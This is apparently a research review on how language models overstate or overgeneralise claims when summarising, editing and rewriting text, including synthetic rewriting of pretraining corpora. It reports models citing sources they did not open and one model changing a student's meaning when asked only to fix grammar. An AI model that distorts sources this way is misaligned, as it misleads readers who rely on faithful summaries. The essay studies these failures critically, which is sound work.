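| From a limited group to a whole category | Disinformation harmed "participants' climate change beliefs" | Disinformation "undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change" |
| From past to present tense | Coffee "did not result in significantly more" irregular heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
| From description to advice | The findings "have immediate implications for government communicators" | Communicators "should consider using more formal communication designs" |

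Two coders classed a text as generalised if it made any claim about results in one of the wider forms. Their agreement with a third coder, corrected for chance, was 0.79 to 0.95. That is far higher than the agreement between people who rate certainty, probably because a change of tense is easier to recognise than a change of tone.

Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts were already generalised. The table shows how many summaries of the same abstracts were generalised after a simple request and after one that told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

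| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

After the simple request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the claims in 48 of the 100 abstracts and narrowed them in three. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because none of its three versions differed significantly from the sources. That is convincing for Claude 2, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised twice as often as the abstracts did. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.064), while the difference for ChatGPT-4.5, which had one more generalised summary, was (p = 0.047). The two models performed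 about equally, so it would be a mistake to treat only one of them as safe.

Asking models for accuracy nearly doubled the overall odds of a generalised conclusion, though DeepSeek generalised much more often and Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly less. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they haven't tested that explanation. The request may also have led models to write longer summaries with more claims, which would give each summary more chances to count as generalised.

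The researchers also compared machine summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries that specialists had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were generalised about as often as the articles. For summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, the odds of being generalised were 4.85 times as high as for the experts' summaries. This is commonly described as "nearly five times as likely", which can make the difference in frequency sound larger than it is. If 40% of the experts' summaries were generalised, for example, about 76% of the machines' summaries would be. Specialists writing for other doctors are also a demanding standard. Machines might compare better with the university press officers whose releases overstated a third of correlational findings.

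### Why scope and certainty come apart

A phrase such as "in 40 older men" limits a claim to the people studied. Dropping it from a summary is similar to dropping "may", because both make the claim stronger than it was in the source.

An edit can widen a claim and hedge it at the same time. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the widened claims often contained words such as "suggests" and "may". One abstract reported that patients given aspirin after joint surgery had more blood clots than those given enoxaparin. Llama 3.3 summarised this as "the study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin". The model added a hedge to a result that had none, but it also turned a result about particular patients into a general claim about two drugs. The coders were right to call that generalised.

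Readers also react differently to the past tense and to hedging. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people 18 research findings to rate, some as bare present-tense claims ("statins reduce…"), some in the past tense and some with "might" or "the study suggests". ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also supplied 50 sets of ratings each. Compared with the bare claim, the past tense lowered ratings of how widely the finding applied by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and hedging lowered them by 0.30. Hedging also made findings slightly less credible (by 0.14 points), whereas the past tense made them very slightly more credible (by 0.05). How far readers believe a claim isn't quite the same as how sure it sounds, but the ratings suggest that a writer can narrow a claim without making it sound doubtful.

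The researchers also asked how best to report a statistically significant result of medium size. Among people, 64% chose "This study suggests" and only 6% chose the bare claim. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare claim in 52% of its replies, and wrote in one of them that hedging can "dilute the message". DeepSeek's answers mostly matched those of the human participants. A model's recommendations may not match how it summarises, but ChatGPT-5 most often chose the same form that older models overused.

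### Research reports by newer models

All ten models in the 2025 study are now old. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested later ones on the harder task of searching for sources and writing a long report with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one model searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another searched them for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (a fair reflection of the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as materially too strong or too broad. The ranges below cover four sets of questions.

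| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu (open research agent) | 59–69% | 7–13% |
| QUEST (open research agent) | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

Newer models still overstate. Claude's advantage over OpenAI's models did not carry over to this task, although the task is too different to show that Claude has become worse at summarising.

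These rates may be too high, because a human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored that high. The scale also measures only overstatement, so it can't show how often a report was too cautious. And it combines different kinds of overstatement. Some conclusions extended a result beyond the conditions of the experiment, as in the 2025 study, and others joined several separate findings into a claim that no source had tested. Only the third kind, which used phrases like "definitively proves", is certainty inflation in the strict sense.

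Part of the cause is that the systems hardly read their sources. Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%, relying otherwise on search results. A model can't preserve a caveat it never saw. To test this, Singha Roy and colleagues gave the two models the full text of the documents they had cited, an instruction to match claims to the evidence, or both:

| Condition | Luna: 3 or more | Sonnet 5: 3 or more |
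|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instruction | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instruction | 12% | 25% |

Each change alone helped a little, and the two together removed more than half of the overstatement. The reports also became 30% to 40% longer, which fits the idea that caveats are lost partly because of compression. The instruction helped, while the earlier request for accuracy had backfired, perhaps because the instruction named the property to preserve instead of forbidding errors in general. But the studies used different models and tasks, so the wording may not be the reason.

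### The conflict over temperature

Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. The model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature $T$ of 1, the model uses these probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one.

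Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they advise using 0 when accuracy matters. In the paraphrasing experiments, however, Belem and colleagues found that certainty was distorted more at 0 than at 1, mostly towards greater certainty. Using temperature 0 to avoid overgeneralisation could therefore make claims sound more certain.

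Both results could be right, because they concern different properties. The likeliest wording might keep the source's past tense but replace a cautious verb with a firmer one. The tasks also differ in how much copying they allow. The likeliest summary may copy many phrases from the source, but even the likeliest paraphrase has to reword them.

The unit of measurement probably affects the size of the gap. A single widened claim makes a whole summary count as generalised. If a summary has five claims and each has an independent 10% chance of widening, 41% of summaries will count. If the chance is 15%, 56% will. A modest effect on each claim can look large across summaries, though this wouldn't explain why the two studies point in opposite directions. The studies also used different models, and only 400 of the 4,900 summaries were generated at temperature 0.

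van Nuenen compared temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1 on 50 of the personal stories. The pattern of stylistic changes was almost the same at each setting, with correlations above 0.96. That shows which features changed most, but the correlation would stay high even if every change became twice as large. Someone could settle the conflict by generating summaries and paraphrases from the same sources at several temperatures, and then coding all of them for both scope and certainty.

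### Essays written and edited with models

The evidence on people who write with a model's help doesn't show a simple rise in certainty. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini, and 28 of those used it for little or none of their text. The rest, who used it heavily, wrote neutral essays 68.9% more often than people without access. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

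The trial is decent evidence against the idea that models push every writer towards a stronger opinion, since more of these essays should then have taken a side. It is weak evidence about expressed certainty, because a model sorted the essays by stance and nobody rated how sure they sounded. Neutral essays aren't necessarily tentative. "Money makes some people happy and not others" takes no side but expresses no doubt. The researchers also didn't randomly assign heavy use. People with no strong opinion about money may have been happier to let the model write, so some of the neutrality may have been their own.

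Abdulhai and colleagues also tested editing, using 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021. Each student had revised a first draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from improving the essay generally to correcting only its grammar.

Two of the edits made the students sound more certain. One student acknowledged that "both sides make valid points" before supporting self-driving cars. In its general revision, GPT-5 mini wrote that "a careful assessment shows" that the benefits outweigh the risks, which presents the student's opinion as the result of an investigation. Another student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku was asked to correct only the grammar, but it dropped "perhaps". It also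 reversed the student's reason, which was that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits, so the conclusion no longer followed.

That edit shows that a model can remove a hedge when nobody has asked for a change in meaning. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose it as an illustration and did not count hedges. The model also had the expert's comments, which in this collection can concern claims and evidence as well as wording. If one of them asked for a firmer conclusion, removing "perhaps" would look more like following instructions.

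### Losing the first person

A model that makes prose impersonal could remove "I think" and "I'm not sure" without specifically targeting doubt, because both phrases need an "I". In the trial, heavy users' essays had about half as many pronouns as unaided essays. When asked for general revisions of the student essays, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%. When asked for minimal edits, they still cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. When the students revised their own drafts, their use of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%.

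These counts include "it", "they" and other pronouns that don't reflect the author's confidence. Van Nuenen counted first-person pronouns separately in personal stories and found that they fell by only 9%. Genre explains some of the difference, since a story about a break-up is much harder to write without "I" than an argument about self-driving cars.

First-person pronouns could fall only slightly even if every "I think" were deleted. If a story used first-person pronouns 20 times, twice in "I think", deleting both phrases would lower the count by 10%, close to the fall that van Nuenen found. Deleting two uses of "I walked" would lower it by the same amount.

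The table compares a request to preserve the author's voice with an ordinary request to improve the story.

| Feature | Effect of an ordinary request | Share of the effect that the voice request prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions | fewer | nearly all |
| Clauses about actions or perceptions | fewer | 97% |
| Abstract nouns | more | 76% |
| Emotional words | more | about 55% |
| Phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back" | more | 33% |
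| First-person actions, such as "I walked" | fewer | 31% |
| "Because" and other causal links | fewer | 17% |
| First-person pronouns | fewer | about 10–15% |

Prompts limit what models add better than what they cut, but contractions and action clauses are exceptions. Models normally cut both, and the request to preserve voice protected them almost completely. Hedges might therefore survive better than pronouns do. The loss of "because" also matters, since a stated reason helps a reader judge how far to trust the claim.

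A rewrite can keep the first person and still lose the speaker's uncertainty. In one story, an insurance executive says that the company has to "make projections" of healthcare costs, which Gemini 3.1 Pro changed to "accurately forecasting" them. It also made the executive's advice much more forceful, changing "I wouldn't just shut yourself off" from opportunities to "I urge you never to close yourself off".

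Models can also add hedges that express no doubt. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote a story about comforting a stranger online, with instructions to preserve the author's voice, it gave the narrator an "almost instinctive" need to help people, "Maybe especially strangers". In the original, the narrator stated without hedging that they loved to keep everyone happy, including strangers. A hedge count would rise even though the narrator was no less sure.

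Even an "I think" that survives polishing may become harder to interpret, because its meaning depends partly on who uses it. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish texts by authors whose age, politics or personality they knew. The content stayed much the same, but classifiers trained on the originals became worse at identifying these traits, and their F1 scores, a standard measure of accuracy, fell by about 6 points out of 100. Scores also fell when the models were asked only to correct syntax and grammar. Telling a cautious writer from one who hedges out of habit depends on the same sort of personal cues, but the study did not test whether readers could still do this after polishing.

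## The rewriting of pretraining corpora by language models

Developers now use language models to paraphrase and summarise hundreds of millions of web pages, then train new models on the output. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, call such rewrites "a standard ingredient" of pretraining corpora. If the rewriting models remove hedges about as often as the models Belem and colleagues tested on single sentences, a good deal of training text could express less doubt than the original pages.

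### Why developers rewrite web text

Good training text is running short. Most of it comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, many of which are messy or duplicated. Two popular datasets, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, discard about 90% of the archive's text, according to *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024). A developer who wants to train on 15 trillion tokens must therefore repeat the remaining pages many times, and the benefit of repetition shrinks after about four passes. Rewriting the pages instead gives the model the same content in new words.

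Rewriting can also clean up pages that are too messy to use and supply formats that are rare online. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) reports that only 2.7% of web data is conversational, although chat is a major use of language models. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in showing that raw web text isn't enough.

The method became popular after *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to rephrase pages from C4, a cleaned-up version of Common Crawl. The model rephrased pages in four styles: language a toddler could understand, Wikipedia-like prose, "terse and abstruse" prose, and question-and-answer. Adding the rephrased text made pretraining about three times faster. The researchers mixed it with original text in equal parts because users make typos and other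 mistakes, and a model trained only on clean prose might not cope with them. Including the original text also kept its hedges in the training data, though that wasn't the purpose.

### How a pipeline runs

Nemotron-CC, a public dataset from the chip company Nvidia, is a good example because Su and colleagues describe most of the steps:

1. **Choose.** Software extracts English text from 99 snapshots of Common Crawl and removes duplicates. Three classifiers score each document's quality, and the developers sort the documents into five levels.
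2. **Split.** Software cuts long documents into segments, because the rewriting model oversimplified long passages. The limit is 512 tokens for Wikipedia-style rewrites and up to 2,000 for other kinds.
3. **Prompt.** Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, rewrites the lowest level in the style of Wikipedia and the highest level in five different ways.
4. **Filter.** Software deletes incomplete outputs and any under 50 tokens. It also strips some formatting and stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:".
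5. **Mix.** The 1.9 trillion tokens of rewritten text join 4.4 trillion tokens of original text.

These filters check the form of a rewrite but not whether it kept the meaning. They could remove caveats, since a segment that contains only a short warning about the rest of the document may produce a rewrite of fewer than 50 tokens. However, to save time and computing power, Su and colleagues did not rewrite the three middle levels, which hold 78% of the original text.

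Some developers worry about faithfulness. The subtitle of *RePro* (2025) describes it as training models to "faithfully recycle the web". One of its baselines, ProX, has a small model clean up documents with editing programs instead of rewriting them. Such edits could still delete a sentence containing a caveat, but they give the model less opportunity to change "may" to "is".

### What the prompts ask for

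*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reprints the five prompts behind Nemotron-CC. The last column of the table is inferred from the prompts' wording, not measured.

| Prompt | Phrase from the instructions | Share of rewritten tokens | Likely effect on signs of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | "in high quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia" | 38% | Drops "I think", since encyclopedias avoid the first person; may keep attributions |
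| Diverse QA Pairs | "provide the correct answers" | 27% | Turns a tentative claim into a definite answer |
| Extract Knowledge | "Disregard content that does not contain useful facts or knowledge" | 16% | Drops remarks such as "I could be wrong" |
| Knowledge List | "factual information, concrete details, key concepts" | 11% | Separates claims from their caveats |
| Distill | "Retain examples, explanations of reasoning processes, and supporting evidence" | 8% | Keeps reasons and evidence; may cut hedges to save words |

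None of the five prompts instructs the model to preserve the source's degree of certainty. Extract Knowledge comes closest, with the instruction "Do not add or alter details" and a request for supporting evidence. A model that treats "probably" as a detail would keep it. The Wikipedia prompt requests a "diverse" paraphrase, which discourages the model from copying words such as "may".

The Diverse QA Pairs prompt might turn the biologist's answer about the reservoir into "What killed the fish? The heat." The prompt presupposes that the text contains a correct answer, but the biologist offered only a guess. A more careful question, such as "What did the biologist think killed the fish?", would keep both the attribution and the doubt. The instructions allow such a question but don't encourage it.

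The amount of shortening also varies. Wikipedia-style rewrites were 83% as long as their sources, while Distill's were only 35% as long. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound surer, so Distill may lose more hedges despite its careful instructions.

Prompts from other projects differ in whether they are likely to preserve uncertainty signals. Niklaus and colleagues took one from DatologyAI's work that calls for a summary "without referencing the text", which would tend to remove phrases like "the author argues". Another calls for a continuation of a text "in the same style as the original". That should preserve a cautious writer's hedging, but the hedges would qualify claims the model made up.

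In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ask a language model for a long article with "complete details", which should favour caveats. Their published example is a rewrite of a shop's page about a Porsche cooling part. The page contains no hedges, but the rewrite still makes its claims slightly stronger. It changes "minor modifications" to "minimal modifications" and adds the phrase "an ideal choice" to describe the part.

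The rewrite also removes signs that the claims came from a seller. On the original page, "Home /" and "More Views" make it fairly obvious that the page is from an online shop, and a sensible reader discounts what shops say about their own products. The rewritten version makes the same claims in the style of an encyclopedia. Counting hedges would not detect this loss, which may be common because so much of the web is advertising.

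### From Nemotron-CC to FinePhrase

Niklaus and colleagues tested many prompts by training a small model on the output of each. The best-scoring prompts produced text further from ordinary prose than a paraphrase. Diverse QA Pairs scored 14.58 on their combined benchmark, ahead of the Wikipedia prompt at 13.14 and unrewritten DCLM at 13.77. Four new formats also beat DCLM: maths problems (15.31), tables (14.83), frequently asked questions (14.45) and tutorials (14.30).

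They used these four formats to make FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens, from web pages in the FineWeb collection. They did the rewriting with SmolLM2, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, because models above about 1 billion brought no consistent gain. The small model kept the computing to about 14,700 hours on a single high-end chip. An earlier project, ReWire, used a 70-billion-parameter model and needed roughly 24 times as much computing to produce fewer tokens.

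The new formats could lead models to drop hedges. The prompt for frequently asked questions specifies "clear, direct answers", and the one for tutorials specifies a "didactic" style. A table cell has little room for "I think it was probably". Developers who choose prompts by benchmark score may therefore unintentionally move towards formats that leave out doubt.

The share of rewritten text in a corpus varies by developer. Among these projects, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026) used the highest share when they adapted English models to Portuguese in *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*. They rewrote 10 billion tokens in four styles and trained on the originals plus about 30 billion tokens of rewrites.

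| Corpus or training mix | Rewritten share | Original text in the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 50% | Pages from C4, which also supplied the text to rewrite |
| Nemotron-CC | 30% | All the documents, including those rewritten |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality subset | 45% | The highest-scoring documents |
| DatologyAI's experiments | 40% | Pages from a different dataset |
| Almeida and colleagues | 75% | The same documents |
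| Niklaus and colleagues, standard test mix | 50% | High-scoring pages from FineWeb |

These shares may overstate how much of a model's training text was rewritten. Nemotron-CC appended each set of questions and answers to the segment it came from. If the token count for that prompt includes the segments, a model wrote only about 23% of the dataset, and much of the text counted as synthetic still has its original hedges. Models also train on other data. A weighted version of Nemotron-CC supplied 7.2 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens for an Nvidia test model. If that version kept the dataset's original proportion of synthetic text, about 14% of the training text was rewritten.

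Much less is public about commercial models. DatologyAI lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 as models whose developers report substantial use of rephrasing or gains from it. The list is good evidence that the practice is widespread, but it doesn't include the share of each model's training data that was rephrased. Also, "synthetic data" in a developer's announcement can mean text that a model wrote from scratch.

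None of these projects treats speech transcripts as a separate source. C4, FineWeb and Common Crawl are general collections of web pages, so they will include some interviews, lectures and podcast transcripts, but none of the projects says how many. DatologyAI's 2.7% figure for conversational text is a poor guide because that category could include forum threads and exclude lectures. The messiest speech may be the most likely to be rewritten. A rough transcript full of false starts would probably get a low quality score, which in Nemotron-CC could send it to the Wikipedia prompt, while a well-edited interview might land in the middle levels, which the model doesn't rewrite.

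### How much rewritten text works best

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models and concluded that the best mix has about 30% rewritten text. Niklaus and colleagues tested shares from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points and got their best scores between 60% and 80%. If rewriting removes hedges, the second mix would lose at least twice as many as the first.

Both figures are less precise than they sound. Kang and colleagues' finer grid of shares has no value between 20% and 50%, so "about 30%" must come from interpolation or from separate runs at 33%. With more data, the 33% runs did about as well as runs at 67%. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, scores rose from 15.8 at 30% to 16.8 at 60%, then stayed flat up to 90%. The differences of 0.1 between 60% and 90% are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

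The two groups probably disagree mainly because they measured different things. Kang and colleagues measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and they tested mostly on ordinary prose such as books, papers and web pages. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, in which a model answers questions. Rewritten text is full of questions with answers, so it resembles the benchmarks more than it resembles ordinary prose.

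Roberts and colleagues used FinePhrase's rewrites throughout and changed only the measure, which makes their study a good check. Their fitted curve levels off at 32% rewritten text for loss on general text and at 77% for question answering. For maths and code, the best share reaches 100%. Both earlier results fit this pattern.

The best share of rewritten text also grows with the computing budget. For general text, it rises from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% in the largest, which trained a 22-billion-parameter model. This is partly because Roberts and colleagues count the computation used for rewriting against each run's budget, and it matters less when training uses more computation. Rewriting 100% of the text would be less worrying in maths and code than in medicine or history, since proofs and programs contain few hedges.

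The best share of rewritten text is higher still when original text is scarce. Roberts and colleagues ran a second set of experiments with only 5 billion tokens of web pages. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the best of the shares they tried was 13% when the computing budget allowed three passes over the pages, and 71% when it allowed 24. They say this shortage is the situation of frontier developers, who want a model better than any that exists and can't simply find more text. If they are right, the share of rewritten text in training data will probably rise.

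### What developers measure

Neither loss nor benchmark accuracy measures calibration. Removing hedges from the training data would raise the loss on test text that still contains them, but only a little, because hedges are perhaps one or two words in a hundred. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did no in-depth human evaluation of safety or subtler abilities.

Two of the benchmarks come closer to measuring honesty than the rest. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong because of popular myths. Maini and colleagues' model scored 44.0 on it after training on rephrased text alone, compared with 40.6 for the mixture and 34.1 for original text alone. SQuAD v2 includes questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer, and a model has to identify these to score well. Niklaus and colleagues' formats also raised scores on SQuAD v2, in one case by almost 19 points.

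Both results are mild evidence against the idea that rewriting makes models less honest. But a model can reject myths and still be overconfident about everything else, and a single SQuAD v2 score can't show whether the model got better at declining to answer or just at finding answers.

Niklaus and colleagues also checked the rewritten text for repeated openings, wrong arithmetic and leaked benchmark questions. In a sample of SmolLM2's maths rewrites, only 57% of the equations were correct, and 23% of the outputs contained no digits. Qwen 3, a model of the same size, got 79% of its equations right and almost always included numbers. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites scored higher on benchmarks, apparently because its outputs were more varied. Since benchmark scores can rise even when about four in ten equations are wrong, they are very unlikely to show when a rewrite has dropped a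 word like "probably".

Rewriting can damage content even when the average score improves. When Almeida and colleagues added rewrites of good documents, their larger model's overall score rose by 3.4 points out of 100, but its general knowledge score fell from 48.2 to 44.8. They suggest that rewriting may sometimes distort facts, but they ran each configuration only once, so the fall could be chance.

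A brief literature search found no audit of hedges or calibration in any rewritten pretraining corpus, though it could have missed one. A basic audit would take little work. Kang and colleagues compared how often individual words appear in rewritten and original text, and found that rewriting narrows the vocabulary slightly. Someone could make the same comparison for "may", "probably" and "I think" in Nemotron-CC or FinePhrase, which are both public. Comparing each rewrite with its source would be better, because it would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of document selection.

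### How many hedges a corpus could lose

Without an audit, the best available figure is a rough calculation. If developers replace a share $f$ of the text with rewrites, and rewriting removes a share $q$ of the hedges in it, the whole corpus loses

$$f \times q = 0.30 \times 0.25 = 7.5\%$$

of its hedges. The 30% is Nemotron-CC's rewritten share and also Kang and colleagues' preferred one. The 25% is an assumption. It is close to the share of scientific paraphrases that became surer in Belem and colleagues' experiments, but a sentence can become surer without losing a hedge. Their smallest model of known size had 8 billion parameters and wrote prose, whereas FinePhrase's rewriting model had 1.7 billion and wrote tables and tutorials. At the 70% share in the middle of Niklaus and colleagues' best range, the loss would be 17.5%.

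The sum also assumes that hedges are evenly spread. If the rewritten documents originally had $d$ times as many hedges per word as the rest, the loss becomes

$$\frac{fd}{fd + (1 - f)} \times q.$$

If the rewritten text originally contained hedges at half the rate of the rest, the loss falls to 4.4%. This might happen if developers rewrote mostly product pages. The loss rises to 11.5% if the rewritten text had twice the rate, as health advice or science blogs might. A small average loss could therefore include large losses in the subjects where doubt matters most.

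Developers usually keep the originals, though, so adding rewrites doesn't remove any hedges. Suppose a corpus has 100 documents with one hedge each, and a developer adds rewrites of 43 of them, which makes rewrites 30% of the new total of 143. If a quarter of the rewrites have lost their hedge, the corpus now contains about 132 hedges, about a third more than it started with. But the average per document has fallen to 0.925, the same 7.5% drop as before.

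Keeping the originals preserves each hedge, but the overall rate of hedging still falls. About 11 of the 100 claims now appear both with and without a hedge. This is better than losing the hedged versions, because the model may still learn that those claims were tentative.

The protection weakens when developers rewrite the same document several times. A top-level document in Nemotron-CC can appear once in its original form and five times as a rewrite. If each rewrite independently has a 25% chance of dropping a hedge, the chance that at least one does is 76%. On average, most of the six versions would still have the hedge, unless the rewrite format is too restrictive to include it. In the worst case, only the original would keep it.

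The original text in a training mix can also come from different documents than the rewritten text. DatologyAI rewrote pages from DCLM and mixed them with a random sample of RedPajama, a different dataset. Both datasets come from the web and may overlap, but the model would generally train on the rewritten pages only in their rewritten form, without the hedges that rewriting removed.

According to Almeida and colleagues, ReWire rewrites poor documents that a quality filter would otherwise discard. The alternative to a rewrite is therefore no document at all, so a rewrite that keeps three quarters of the original's hedges still adds hedges to the corpus. It raises the corpus's average rate of hedging only if its own rate is higher than that of the surrounding text.

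Developers have good reasons, unrelated to hedges, to keep using original text. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, mixing in original pages beat training on rewrites alone for all four formats. The gain was largest for tutorials, from 12.32 to 14.30, and almost zero for maths problems. Much of it came from tests of common sense. Kang and colleagues likewise found that rewritten text alone was no better than raw web text. As long as this holds, most corpora will keep a large amount of text that no developer has rewritten.

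But a chatbot may have rewritten some of that text before the crawler found it. Roberts and colleagues used only pages archived before 2023, to limit how much machine-written text got into their original data. Nemotron-CC's snapshots run into 2024, so people probably used chatbots to polish some of its "original" pages before posting them. Keeping the original version of such a page doesn't recover the writer's first draft.

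## What theory predicts when hedges disappear from training text

A rewritten corpus can keep every original claim yet give a model fewer cues about which claims are reliable. Information theory limits how much a rewriter can preserve, and simple arithmetic shows how quickly the loss can grow. Predicting what a model will learn from the rewritten text is harder, partly because models can also learn uncertainty from documents that contradict one another.

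### What a rewriter can add

Suppose that when authors are less sure, they hedge more and are wrong more often. A hedge then carries information about both the author's confidence and the truth of the claim. Mutual information, written $I(X;W)$, measures how much seeing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $W$. It is zero when the two are unrelated.

Let $W$ be the author's confidence, $X$ the original text and $Y$ the rewrite. If the rewriter has nothing to go on but $X$, the data processing inequality applies, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state as

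$$I(Y;W) \leq I(X;W).$$

A rewrite can't contain more information about how sure the author was than the original did. It can contain as much, for example if the rewriter only changes "probably" to "most likely". A rewriter that puts "perhaps" in front of a plain claim adds a hedge but no information about how sure the author was.

The limit is looser if $W$ is whether the claim is true. A language model that rewrites a page has also learned from many other pages, so its output depends on more than $X$, and the inequality no longer applies. If the model had learned elsewhere that a chemical spill killed the fish in the reservoir, it could add a doubt to the biologist's claim about heat. The rewrite would then be more accurate about the cause of the deaths but less faithful to what the biologist thought.

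Finzi and colleagues argue that the inequality can mislead people about synthetic data because it assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. The game-playing program AlphaZero started from little more than the rules of chess, and computation alone took it to superhuman play. Real models have limited computing power, so a rewrite that makes the same content easier to learn can help them, even though the inequality seems to imply that it can't.

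If an editor turns both "the dam may leak" and "the dam leaks" into "the dam leaks", a model can't determine from that sentence alone which author was unsure, however much computation it uses. It would need a clue elsewhere in the text, such as a mention that the author had seen only two readings.

### A thousand claims

An invented corpus contains 1,000 claims, of which authors hedged 500 and stated the other 500 plainly. The hedged claims are true 60% of the time, and the plain claims 95% of the time. The table shows how different rewrites affect the corpus. AUROC is computed by ranking plain claims as more confident than hedged ones and counting ties as half.

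| Rewrite | Hedged claims | Plain claims | Information about truth, bits per claim | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500, 60% true | 500, 95% true | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Remove 200 hedges at random | 300, 60% true | 700, 85% true | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Remove all 500 hedges | none | 1,000, 77.5% true | 0 | 0.50 |
| Remove 200 hedges, all from true claims | 300, 33% true | 700, 96% true | 0.34 | 0.88 |

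In the second row, 120 of the 200 stripped claims are true. Adding the 475 true claims that were plain from the start gives 595 true claims out of 700, or 85%. If the rewriter strips every hedge, 775 of the 1,000 plain claims are true.

Removing 40% of the hedges loses about 64% of the information that hedging gave about which claims are true. The remaining hedges mean what they did before, but the plain claims now include some that the writers were unsure of. A reader who still expects plain claims to be right 95% of the time will be overconfident by 10 percentage points. If the reader notices the change and expects 85% instead, they will be well calibrated, but still worse at picking out the false claims than they were before the hedges were removed.

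The last row shows that a rewriter with perfect knowledge of the facts could more than double the information in the original by removing hedges only from true claims. Belem and colleagues found almost no link between a model's assessment of a claim and whether the model strengthened it, so random removal is probably closer to what happens in practice.

The size of the loss also depends on how informative the hedges were. If people hedged mostly out of politeness and 90% of the hedged claims were true, stripping every hedge would only lower the accuracy of plain claims from 95% to 92.5%.

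### Repeated rewriting

Rewriters add hedges as well as removing them. Let $u$ be the chance that a hedged claim loses its hedge in one pass, and $d$ the chance that a plain claim gains one. If $h_t$ is the hedged share of claims after $t$ passes, then

$$h_{t+1} = (1-u)\,h_t + d\,(1-h_t).$$

The share stops changing when losses equal gains, so that $u\,h = d\,(1-h)$. It therefore settles at

$$h^* = \frac{d}{u+d}.$$

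With $u = 0.2$ and $d = 0.05$, the hedged share settles at 20%. A corpus that starts at 50% falls to 42.5% after one pass, 27% after five and 22% after ten, while a corpus that starts at 10% rises to 20%. The model therefore predicts that repeated rewriting makes texts converge, as the sweetener passages did in Ghafouri and Ferrara's relays, but not that it always makes them more certain.

The hedges that remain also become less informative, because some were added to claims whose authors were sure. At first, every claim whose author was unsure has a hedge and no other claim does. Each pass multiplies the difference between the shares of the two groups that are hedged by $1-u-d$, or 0.75 here. At the start, 60% of the hedged claims and 95% of the plain ones are true. After five passes over the 1,000 claims, the figures are about 70% and 80%.

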